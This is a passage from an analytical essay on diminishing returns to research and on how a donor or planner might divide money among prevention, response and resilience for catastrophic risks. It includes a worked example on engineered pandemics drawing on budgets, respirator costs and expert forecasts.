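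According to a companion post by Cotton-Barratt, this assumes that the difficulty of the problems is spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems aren't much more or less valuable than easy ones. The pattern also fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next most valuable, as a vaccine against every possible virus might be.

He also checked whether the law holds when researchers don't know which problems are easy. In a spreadsheet model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, people worked on all of them at once. As total work rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of about four, where the law predicts five. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the predicted two, because few problems remained and each got more attention. He doubted that real fields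 behave like that, since work on old questions usually raises new ones. But he expected the law to be unreliable at the beginning and end of a field.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached a similar law in 1978. Cotton-Barratt explains that Rescher started instead from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. If resources double every 15 years and each 15 years brings the same number of discoveries, then each doubling yields the same number. A review of Rescher's later book on the subject, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that progress slows further as the standard of quality rises.

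Rescher's inference has a weakness, because discoveries would also arrive steadily if they simply took time and extra money made little difference. People may also raise their standards for what counts as first-rate as science grows. Cotton-Barratt reached the law through his theoretical model before he knew of Rescher's work, which gives it some independent support, but his examples have similar problems. For example, new drug approvals in the United States rose roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research grew exponentially, but he acknowledged that it was unclear whether the shortage of easy discoveries fully explained this.

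His example of *experience curves* is more useful here. When total production of a good doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. The law of logarithmic returns predicts this if firms learn in proportion to what they produce and improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. An experience curve is a power law, and an α of 0.3 means each doubling of production lowers the cost by about 19%.

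The law may need changing for young fields. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. Rescher's principle fitted except in the early phases, when the number of first-rate contributors grew more like the square root of the total. The relationship also fluctuated widely, and the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

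Suppose the number of halvings at a stage also grew with the square root of resources. The second, third and fourth halvings would then cost three, five and seven times as much as the first, a much slower rise than the power law's tenfold increase with each halving. Spreading the budget would still be right, but the shares would be more unequal. If the same money produced twice as many halvings at one stage as at another, the more productive stage should get four times as much money, compared with twice as much under the power law.

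### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reported that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity across a wide range of products, industries and firms. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviewed the work that followed and found that, with few exceptions, steady proportional progress needs more and more research.

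The size of the effect varies enormously between fields. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by roughly 7% a year. If research caused all of that progress, 1% more research brought about 5% more density. For major American crops, yields rose by 1.5% a year over four decades while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, so 1% more research brought only 0.2% to 0.3% more yield. If a breakthrough probability fell with added resources as fast as chip density rose with added research, each halving would need only about 15% more resources. If it followed crop yields, each halving would need between eight and 40 times as much. A planner who took a single value of α from research in general would have little idea which of these to expect.

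Some economists reject the conclusion that ideas are getting scarcer. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research is rising. Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the work, gives an increase of about 50% since 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure of a rise. Breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled. Firms' growth, however, has declined once the researchers account for patents, and Asterisk attributes this to markets that no longer let the most innovative firms expand.

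Whether research productivity has declined is still disputed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several grounds for challenging the decline, including flawed measurement, and adds that these challenges have also been criticised. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods for measuring returns to research and warns that the difficulties can make the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

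### From discoveries to probabilities of catastrophe

Even a firm result about discoveries would not establish how discoveries change q. If each discovery lowers q by the same proportion, logarithmic returns produce the power law, and the planner should spread the money in proportion to α. This assumption fits defences that act in sequence on the same threat, such as air filters that stop most of a virus and masks that stop most of what remains.

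If each discovery removes the same number of percentage points from q, spreading the budget is sensible while q is high, but once q is low it can be better to concentrate on one stage and bring its q to zero. Suppose a stage starts with $1 million and a q of 60%, and each doubling of resources lowers q by ten points. The first halving of q costs $7 million, the second about $14.6 million and the third about $15.4 million, but the fourth costs only $11.3 million. This pattern fits discoveries that each deal with a separate cause of failure.

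A similar issue affects the data on ideas. Clancy cites American corn, where yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008 while research stayed roughly constant. Bloom and his co-authors would count this as declining productivity, because 1.5 bushels is a smaller percentage of a bigger harvest. Their critics reply that the same effort kept producing the same gain. The percentage is the right measure for breakthrough probabilities, but there steady gains have the opposite effect, because a reduction of one percentage point a year is a growing fraction of a falling probability. So if a constant research effort saves fewer extra years of life over time, as Clancy reports for several diseases, each halving of the death rate doesn't necessarily take more research.

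The findings by Fort and colleagues raise another difficulty, because patents count inventions, but a planner needs those inventions to be used. A better mask lowers g only if factories make it and people wear it. If inventions keep coming but fewer reach the public, the returns that matter for a stage may diminish even though ideas are no harder to find.

Catastrophe prevention also provides less feedback. Chip makers can measure density every year and farmers weigh every harvest, so they soon find out which ideas work, but nobody can observe how much a grant has lowered the chance that an engineered pandemic goes global. People may therefore be worse at choosing the best projects first. If so, returns would diminish less steeply at the start because some good options would remain.

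On balance, it is reasonable to expect that halvings will usually get more expensive, especially where a stage has many possible projects with very different costs. The evidence for any particular curve is much weaker. A planner who knows that a stage depends on one large project, or on closing a short list of similar gaps, should trust that knowledge over the general pattern.

### Do returns rise as extinction becomes less likely?

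Reducing extinction risk might seem to have increasing returns, which would be a reason to concentrate the budget rather than spread it. If humanity faces the same risk every year, its expected survival time in years is one divided by that risk. Cutting the annual risk from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the expected time from 500 years to 1,000, and cutting it to 0.05% raises it to 2,000. Each halving adds twice as many years as the one before.

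The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't change which stage should come first. If p is the annual risk from a single chain and there are no other threats, the expected survival time is 1/(c × g × e). Halving any one of the three factors doubles that time. For any given budget, the split that minimises p also maximises survival time, so the equal-marginal condition and the five curves lead to the same allocation as before.

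The total worth spending can change. If the power laws have αs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.6, then p under a well-divided budget is proportional to the budget raised to the power −0.6. Survival time grows as the budget to the power 0.6, so doubling the budget multiplies survival time by about 1.5. Returns to spending still diminish, although each halving of p adds more survival time than the last. If the αs summed to more than one, survival time would grow faster than the budget, and there would be a strong case for a very large programme.

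Gambles are an exception, because averaging survival times gives more weight to the best outcomes. One project might be certain to halve p, while another has an even chance of cutting p to a tenth or doing nothing. The certain project reduces average p to 50% of its original value, compared with 55% for the gamble. But if the reduction is permanent, the gamble increases expected survival time to 5.5 times its original value, while the certain project only doubles it. Someone who wants to maximise expected survival time might prefer the stage with the gamble.

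The argument also holds only if there are no other risks. If humanity faces a further 0.1% a year from threats that this budget can't affect, halving p from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the expected survival time from 333 years to 500. The next halving raises it to 667 and the one after that to 800, so the gains soon shrink. Spending on this chain can never raise the expected survival time above 1,000 years. The gains shrink even faster if the work protects people only for a limited period. Cutting the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 5% raises the chance of surviving it by five percentage points, but the next halving adds only two and a half.

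## What does it show that few people work on a stage?

A small budget may mean that a stage still has easy gains, or that people have found nothing useful to do there. A planner has to weigh both possibilities.

On the power-law curve, q = A·R^(−α), the slope is −αq/R, so the next dollar lowers q by the fraction

h(R) = α/R.

This is tractability multiplied by neglectedness, if we measure neglectedness as 1/R, the fraction by which one more dollar increases a stage's resources.

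### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The same product appears in a well-known framework for comparing whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. 80,000 Hours credits the framework to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and worked out a more precise version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- **Importance** (or scale) is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
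- **Tractability** (or solvability) is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent added to the resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage that an extra dollar adds to the resources.

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per dollar. If we care only about extinction, importance is the same for every stage of a single risk, so only α/R matters. If we also care about smaller disasters, importance differs between stages, so we have to multiply α/R by the value of a proportional reduction at each stage.

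### An example with unequal budgets

Suppose the world has spent $90 million on prevention, $9 million on response and $1 million on resilience for some risk, and α is 0.3 at every stage.

| Stage | Resources so far | Increase from another $1 million | Resulting fall in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $90 million | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Response | $9 million | 11% | 3.1% |
| Resilience | $1 million | 100% | 19% |

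A donor with $5 million should give it all to resilience. Resilience would then have $6 million, still less than response, so even the last dollar does more good there than it would elsewhere. The gift lowers p by about 42%, compared with 30% if it were split equally among the three stages and 1.6% if it all went to prevention. Response should get a share only after resilience has received $8 million, which brings both to $9 million. Prevention should get nothing until both have caught up with it, which takes $170 million in total.

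The 19% is the least reliable figure in the table, because the power law is least believable where resources are close to zero. If we use the version that starts from a finite probability, with a = 1 as before, another $1 million for resilience lowers p by 11%. The figure for response falls only slightly, to 2.8%, and the one for prevention barely changes.

The stages may also differ in tractability. On the original curve, resilience would have to be about 63 times less tractable than prevention before the next $1 million did more good in prevention. For the next dollar alone, the figure is 90 times, but resilience's advantage shrinks as its budget doubles. If resilience were 63 times less tractable, doubling its budget would lower e by only 0.3%. When 80,000 Hours began to define tractability by the effect of doubling resources, it suggested that a doubling might solve 10% to 100% of an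 easy problem and 1% of one where progress is slow. Resilience would therefore have to be close to hopeless, not just difficult, before the next $1 million did more good in prevention.

The choice between resilience and response is less clear, because response is the better option if resilience is more than about 6.6 times less tractable. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where a two-point difference represents a factor of ten. With equal tractability, resilience would score almost four points above prevention and almost two points above response. The organisation is reasonably confident in a lead of four points or more, but treats a lead of three or fewer as a close call.

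### Keeping the definitions consistent

The factors give the right answer only if they all describe the same stage and the same resources. Suppose $100,000 of the money for resilience went to underground refuges. Someone who used that figure for R but kept α at 0.3 would calculate that another $1 million for refuges would lower e by 51%. But 0.3 is the α for resilience as a whole, where another $1 million lowers e by only 19%. The α for refuges is probably much lower, because they are only one of the things that determine whether people survive.

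80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, and that people can change a problem's ranking by redefining it. The narrow problem may really be better, as with malaria, which looks more pressing than global health in general because it is an unusually promising part of it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for looking at individual solutions so that good ones don't get overlooked, though it acknowledges that solutions are harder to list than problems and that nobody has thought of some of them yet. But if we divide a stage finely enough, we can always find a part with no funding. A proposal to store beans in one village might have no funding, and we would learn almost nothing about its value from that.

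A planner can also easily count neglect twice, by calling resilience very tractable because nobody has tried the obvious projects and then multiplying by its neglectedness. Since α measures the effect of a percentage increase, 1/R already includes the advantage of a small budget.

### Why has nobody worked on it?

People prefer to spend money where they expect results, so a stage's budget is some evidence about α. The example so far has left this out. 80,000 Hours cites ageing, which causes a great deal of ill health but receives little direct research, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to prevent.

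If people can usually tell which stages are tractable, neglect is evidence that a stage is hopeless. Suppose that 50 of 100 stages are tractable and 50 are hopeless, and that nobody works on 20% of the tractable stages and 80% of the hopeless ones. That leaves 10 tractable and 40 hopeless stages that nobody works on. A planner who picks one of these 50 at random has a 20% chance of picking a tractable stage, compared with 50% if they had picked from all 100.

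If people ignore stages for reasons unrelated to tractability, the chance stays at 50%. The essay *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that the heuristic applies only when a problem is neglected for reasons unrelated to its relevance and tractability.

Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose poor incentives keep people away from 70 of the 100 stages, half of them tractable, and people treat the other 30 as before. Then nobody works on 38 tractable and 47 hopeless stages, so a neglected stage has about a 45% chance of being tractable. A good explanation for why a stage is neglected can therefore restore most of the lost confidence that it is tractable.

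80,000 Hours offers several such explanations. It argues that society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations. Its guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on* adds that people rarely prepare for new kinds of disaster (they buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, for example), respond most to victims they can relate to, and prefer causes that are already popular.

An explanation for the neglect of one stage has to account for why people neglect it more than the others. Caring too little about future generations might lead people to spend too little on all three defences, but it wouldn't explain why they had spent 90 times as much on prevention as on resilience. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that the world has little experience of very large disasters explains the difference better, because people see many small disasters begin and almost never see a global one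 run its course.

The reason for the neglect can also show what kind of work to do, as *Neglectedness is not enough* points out. If governments ignore a stage because the benefits would go mostly to other countries, an agreement to share the cost may help more than further research. If specialists in two fields each assume the other is handling the stage, someone may only need to bring them together.

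### The value of looking first

Suppose a donor has $1 million and believes that resilience has a 20% chance of being tractable, with α = 0.3, and an 80% chance of being hopeless, with α = 0. The donor is confident that α is 0.3 for response. Giving the money to resilience without further investigation lowers p by an average of 3.8% (20% of 19%), while giving it to response lowers p by 3.1%. Resilience is still slightly better, but its sixfold advantage has almost gone. If the chance that resilience is tractable were below about 17%, the donor should choose response.

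Suppose the donor could first pay $100,000 for a study that settled the question, leaving $900,000. If the study found resilience tractable, which has a 20% chance, the remaining money would go to resilience and lower p by 17.5%. Otherwise it would go to response and lower p by 2.8%. The average reduction is about 5.8%, roughly 1.5 times that of the best choice without a study. The study would be worth buying at any price up to about $470,000.

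| Plan for $1 million | Average fall in p |
|---|---|
| Response, without a study | 3.1% |
| Resilience, without a study | 3.8% |
| A $100,000 study that is right four times in five, then the better stage | 4.7% |
| A conclusive $100,000 study, then the better stage | 5.8% |

A conclusive study is worth $100,000 to this donor if the probability that resilience is tractable is between about 2% and 69%. Outside that range, the study is too unlikely to change the donor's decision to justify its cost. Other people can use the result too, so a study may be worth funding even when its value to a single donor is less than its cost. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that working on new problems helps show which problems are most pressing.

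*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that even a shallow investigation of a problem gives much stronger evidence than its neglectedness. The calculation broadly supports this. Knowing that few people work on resilience helps the donor decide where to look, but funding a fairly cheap, imperfect study first is still better than acting immediately. However, studies of an extinction risk may be much less accurate than the one in the table, because nobody can run a trial of recovery from a global catastrophe.

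The 20% comes from invented probabilities, and a planner's own estimate may not be much better. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on rough calculations that use the framework, warns that they can easily become "conclusion-laundering", in which people restate their existing opinions as numbers without adding independent evidence. A donor who already favors resilience could reach almost any answer by choosing a figure for how often people abandon a tractable stage. It would be more useful to find out whether anyone has seriously studied the stage and, if so, why they stopped.

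### Which resources count?

A stage may have far more resources than its official budget suggests. Farming, food storage and hospitals could all help people survive a catastrophe, even though nobody funds them to prevent extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention researcher Nick Beckstead's argument that extra disaster shelters would have a limited effect because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. A planner who ignores that protection will overestimate what a new refuge would add.

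80,000 Hours calls this *indirect effort*. Little money goes directly into preventing ageing, for example, but most of the progress on it probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Because indirect effort is hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and accounts for indirect effort by lowering the problem's tractability score.

The two methods agree if a planner uses either one consistently. Suppose direct spending on resilience is $1 million, and farming and other ordinary activities contribute as much as another $25 million of well-aimed spending would. If we count everything, R is $26 million, α is 0.3, and the next $1 million lowers e by about 1.1%. If we count only direct spending, R is $1 million, but a 1% increase in direct spending raises total resources by only 0.04%, so α for direct spending is about 0.0115 and α/R is the same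 as before.

If the planner mixes the methods, taking R from the direct budget and α from resources as a whole, the next $1 million seems to lower e by 19% when it really lowers it by 1.1%. At 1.1%, resilience would be a worse choice than response, unless response also had a lot of hidden support. Response probably would have some, from hospitals and public health departments, so the planner has to search equally hard for hidden support at every stage. 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, because even obscure problems usually have somebody working on them.

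It also matters how long past spending remains useful. According to 80,000 Hours' guide, malaria nets last only two years, so a planner buying nets should count spending within those two years. For a malaria vaccine, all past research is relevant. Suppose the $90 million for prevention paid for 30 years of security guards, at $3 million a year. Paying for guards last year provides no security this year, so R is $3 million, and another $1 million lowers c by about 8%, though only for a year. If the $90 million paid for research that is still useful, R is $90 million and another $1 million lowers c by 0.3%.

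### Money that will arrive later

Money that governments have promised but not yet paid counts too. If they have promised another $9 million for resilience, the donor's $1 million would eventually raise the total from $10 million to $11 million and lower e by 2.8%, slightly less than the 3.1% for response.

But if a catastrophe comes before the governments pay, the donor's money will have doubled the resources available. Suppose a global catastrophe is equally likely to come before or after the $9 million arrives. The $1 million then lowers the risk of extinction by about 13%. This is closer to 19% than to 2.8% because most of the risk falls in the earlier period, when defences are weaker. A planner therefore needs to know when other funding will arrive as well as how much.

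Cotton-Barratt applied similar reasoning to research. If nobody does a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it later, so the value of doing it now is how much further ahead the field will be at each point in the future. In his illustration, resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Under logarithmic returns, each 3% increase in resources brings 0.6 months of healthy life. If a donor adds 3% today, the field is 0.6 months further ahead at first. After about 23 years, total resources have doubled, so the same gift is 1.5% of the total and the lead has shrunk to about 0.3 months.

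By this argument, early work on a neglected stage is most valuable if the danger may come soon. If the danger is decades away and the field is about to grow quickly, much of the early work will only do sooner what others would have done later. Some early work might also attract later funding. Donny Feng, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that funding a little-known area can draw other donors' attention to it, while money for a well-known area is more likely to pay for work that someone else would have funded.

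A lot of money may also arrive after a disaster begins, especially for response. Suppose governments would then spend $1 billion, but so late that each dollar achieved only as much as five cents spent in advance. That would add the equivalent of $50 million in advance spending, bringing the total for response to $59 million. Another $1 million of advance work on response would then lower g by 0.5%, compared with 3.1% if no late money were coming.

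It would be better to spend the $1 million on making the late money more useful. If a set of emergency plans raised the value of each late dollar from five cents to six, it would add the equivalent of $10 million and lower g by 4.6%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation, such as keeping response capabilities ready and having plans that people can carry out quickly. They also warn that the disaster may interfere with the response, so plans for a power cut should not be stored on computers.

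Funding that arrives only after a disaster begins is not reliable for every risk. A large asteroid does global damage at once, so there is no small early disaster to respond to. A collapse of communications or trust might prevent governments from spending the money well, and at the resilience stage there may be no functioning governments left to spend it.

Donors also have to account for what other donors give. Suppose 20 donors with $1 million each read the same table and all give to resilience. Resilience ends up with $21 million and response stays at $9 million. They would have done better to bring both stages to $15 million, though in this example p ends up only about 5% higher than it would have been with that split. They could have avoided the mistake by giving one at a time and following the rule of thumb, provided that each donor knew what the earlier ones had given. 80,000 Hours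 accordingly advises people working as a large group to look for the best overall allocation and ask which way the current one should move.

### Objections to neglectedness as a criterion

*Against neglectedness* points out that the formula fails when nobody has worked on a problem, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase and tractability is undefined. This criticism of α/R at zero is fair but matters little in practice, since a planner can use a curve that starts at a finite value or count the indirect effort that nearly every stage receives.

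The essay also objects that the framework is just a complicated way of writing the good done per dollar. The percentage increase in resources appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, as any other quantity would. A planner who can estimate the effect of the next $1 million directly indeed doesn't need to calculate α and R. But separating them helps people who have no idea what one more dollar would do, because they can often look up R and may have some idea of what a doubling would achieve. 80,000 Hours replied to an early draft of the essay that the tractability factor in its own framework was really an elasticity, the standard economic measure of how strongly one percentage change affects another. The essay responded that the new name didn't remove the difficulties.

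A more serious objection is that returns should diminish more slowly where there is more to do. *Against neglectedness* makes this argument by comparing creating a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. In the power law with a finite start, the next dollar lowers q by the fraction α/(R + 1/a), where 1/a is roughly the amount of money a stage can absorb before returns fall much. In the example, a = 1 made this amount $1 million. If it were $100 million at every stage, another $1 million would lower p by 0.30% at resilience, 0.27% at response and 0.16% at prevention. Resilience would still come first, but with less than twice the effect of prevention, and a small difference in tractability would reverse the order. Resilience's small budget is a strong argument for funding it only if $90 million is enough to use up a large part of the opportunities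 at a stage.

Some critics think that extra work in a nearly empty area may achieve less than it would in a busier one. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes changing position on fish bred as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. Saulius had seen it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on these issues, but came to see it as a disadvantage too, because anyone who started would face set-up costs and have no earlier knowledge to build on. *Against neglectedness* adds that people may need to do a lot of groundwork before they can identify the easiest opportunities. Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because of fixed costs, learning, and benefits that grow as more people take part.

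Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment would make earlier investment more valuable by helping to build storage, grids and related industries, so a donor who avoided solar because it was already well funded might miss some of the largest benefits.

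80,000 Hours accepts in its guide that returns may increase within organisations, or where fewer than 100 people work on an issue, but expects them to diminish in broad areas. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025), which its author describes as a draft, argues that the ITN formula is only the chain rule of calculus and doesn't assume diminishing returns. The returns curve can have any shape, including one with set-up costs, as long as we measure tractability at the current level of resources.

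That reply supports the formula but not the rule of thumb. If α changes with R, a planner can still calculate α/R, but can't assume that the stage with the smallest budget is the best choice. On the early part of an S-shaped curve, α grows faster than R, so the next dollar achieves more as the budget rises. The page *ITN framework* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an alternative in which MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with *leverage*, the effect of existing work on the value of further work. Leverage covers constant and increasing returns, but a planner can't find it by looking up a budget and needs to know the curve, which someone relying on the rule of thumb usually doesn't.

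The set-up objection seems strong for a stage with 20 people and no established methods, and a donor to such a stage should ask whether the available money will get the work past its early phase. The objection is weaker for a stage that already has several research groups but much less money than other stages.

Money and people aren't interchangeable. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people solve a large share of problems, so how well a person suits a problem can matter more than diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours replied that it does include personal fit, which can change a problem's score by up to a factor of 100. A comment under the essay suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. In the power law, an extra dollar would then lower q by a fraction α/(2F), where F is the funding, and an extra person would lower it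 by a fraction α/(2T), where T is the number of people.

Under this formula, a donor should compare the stages by how much money they have, and someone choosing a career should compare them by how many people work on them. Suppose resilience has $1 million and 300 people, while response has $9 million and five people, and the two are equally tractable. An extra dollar does nine times as much good at resilience as at response, but an extra person does 60 times as much good at response.

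## How would the rule divide work on an engineered pandemic?

Cotton-Barratt gave no figures for his pandemic example. Governments and researchers have since published enough budgets, staff numbers and prices to try the rule on it, in six steps:

1. Fix the goal.
2. List the stages, and decide where each measure counts.
3. Count the resources that each stage has and will receive anyway.
4. Judge what proportional reduction the next sum could buy at each stage.
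5. Find out why a thin stage is thin.
6. Pay for a trial or a study before moving a lot of money.

The goal here is to lower p, the probability that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction in the next ten years. A health ministry would have a broader goal and would give prevention and response extra weight because they also stop smaller pandemics.

Prevention includes controlling access to dangerous pathogens and screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for researchers screen an order by checking both the customer and the requested sequence before shipping it. Prevention also includes laboratory safety, for which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest failsafe systems and working routines that make accidents less likely. Response includes early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and fast vaccines. Resilience means keeping essential workers alive so that power,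 water and food supplies don't fail, and maintaining refuges that the disease can't reach.

We'll count a stockpile of masks for essential workers under resilience, because its main purpose is to keep basic services running after a pandemic has gone global.

### Where the money and people are

The United States publishes the most detailed figures. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), covers ASPR and three other health agencies. They received $6.7 billion in the 2025 financial year for medical countermeasures, which are mainly vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. Nearly all of this is spending on response. Some of it goes to chemical and nuclear threats, but new infectious diseases and products that work against many threats make up about 65% of the agencies' projected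 needs over five years.

Prevention seems to get much less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*, the US government had spent or allocated over $36 billion on biodefence since 2001. About 2% of federal biodefence money went on stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, which would be about $720 million of that total. The 2% figure is almost twenty years old, and it misses a lot of prevention work, because treaties, export rules and laboratory regulations cost governments little.

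Measured in dollars, the American budget is the reverse of Cotton-Barratt's example. Applying the rule to these totals would move money from response to prevention. But Cotton-Barratt was talking about technical work to slow an engineered pandemic, which is a small part of the response budget. Of the $3.7 billion in the 2026 operating plan (ASPR, 2026), $10 million is for countermeasures against "Disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified yet.

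Staffing is even more uneven. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. About ten were working on sequencing methods to detect a pathogen that spreads without symptoms, and nobody was working full time on making ordinary buildings safe in an emergency. By contrast, the federal bodies involved in American biodefence employed tens of thousands of people in 2024 and had more than $20 billion a year, according to the insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2025), before the government began cutting many of their programmes.

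Both counts can be right, because most of those employees work on other things, such as ordinary outbreaks and basic biology. Some of their work would still help in an engineered pandemic. A planner who takes R from Snyder-Beattie's count therefore has to use a lower α than one who takes it from the federal budget.

Response is also likely to get several billion dollars a year whatever a private donor does. The four agencies put their needs for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion, and expect a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026. That shortfall is a poor guide to what extra money would achieve, because the agencies made the estimate without regard to competing priorities. It is also slightly too large, because the multiyear budget assumes $750 million for the national stockpile of medical supplies in 2026, while the final operating plan provides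 $1 billion. Funding may be falling, though. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* proposes $355 million less than the agency got in 2026, and CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports criticism of deep cuts to preparedness during outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola.

### Has the gap closed since COVID-19?

Cotton-Barratt was speaking in February 2020, before most people had thought about COVID-19. Research has advanced since then. A US government grant paid to develop a better reusable mask, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, looks for unknown viruses in wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States.

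Governments have been slower to buy supplies and make plans. Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order for reusable masks, from the US Department of Defense. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* found that the government was slow to carry out its 2023 biological security strategy, and that some departments had concentrated on chronic risks rather than severe pandemics or engineered threats. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, criticised a draft New Zealand briefing that covers earthquakes and solar storms for neglecting global catastrophes, including engineered pandemics.

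So the gap has narrowed in research but remains wide in purchases and planning. It lies within response and resilience, in measures that would work against any pathogen. Whether these measures deserve money depends on what they cost and how well they work.

### What could the next sum buy?

The best available figures for prevention are expert guesses. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI had made such an attack much easier, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

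That is a fall of 68%, or about 1.6 halvings, for the two measures together, and the published summary doesn't separate their effects. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far less severe than extinction, and a government with its own laboratories might not need to buy DNA. The scenario may also be further off than the experts thought. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which AI helped beginners with laboratory tasks less than most forecasters had expected. There is still work to do on screening, though. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from the same year that supports making it mandatory.

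Prevention can also take very little effort. Some scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and after discussing the danger, nearly all of these scientists agreed that nobody should make them. Snyder-Beattie guesses that these discussions lowered the risk by a factor of two to four, or one to two halvings. If he is right, the case fits the rule of thumb poorly, because it shows that a stage with a long history of work can still offer easy gains when people discover a new danger.

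The best-documented measure for the later stages is the *elastomeric respirator*, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars*, a written version of Snyder-Beattie's plan, compares it with disposable N95 masks.

| | Disposable N95 | Elastomeric respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in particles breathed in | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times or more |
| Price of one mask | $0.50 to $1 | $20 to $80 |
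| Cost per day over six months | $0.25 to $0.50 | $0.10 to $0.50 |

If two people both wear respirators that also filter the air they breathe out, the reductions multiply. A 100-fold reduction from each respirator becomes a 10,000-fold reduction, which Snyder-Beattie believes would stop even measles. At current prices, reusable respirators aren't always cheaper per day than disposable ones. He is fairly confident that manufacturers could cut the price to $10, or less than six cents a day over six months.

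Reusable respirators are also much easier to stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. The national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks in 2022, enough for just over ten days at one mask per worker per day. Supplying these workers for six months would take nine billion disposable masks at that rate, or 50 million reusable respirators at one per worker.

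It is less clear how consistently people would wear them. Snyder-Beattie says healthcare workers dislike them because they look frightening and make it harder to talk, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) cites research finding that healthcare workers in high-risk settings prefer them. The National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026) reports that one workshop speaker described heat stress as a substantial barrier to wearing tight masks in milking parlours. People would be more motivated in a pandemic that killed nearly everyone who caught it, but heat would still be a problem.

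Cleaner indoor air would protect people when they take their masks off to eat and sleep. One option is to release a vapour such as triethylene glycol, which the natural gas industry already uses in large quantities. It kills airborne pathogens and seems very safe to breathe, though Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of long exposure. Tests in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found reductions of about 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie expects a reduction of only about 30-fold in a real building, because moving air carries the vapour away. *The Four Pillars* estimates that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to work out how people could make buildings safe with materials at hand.

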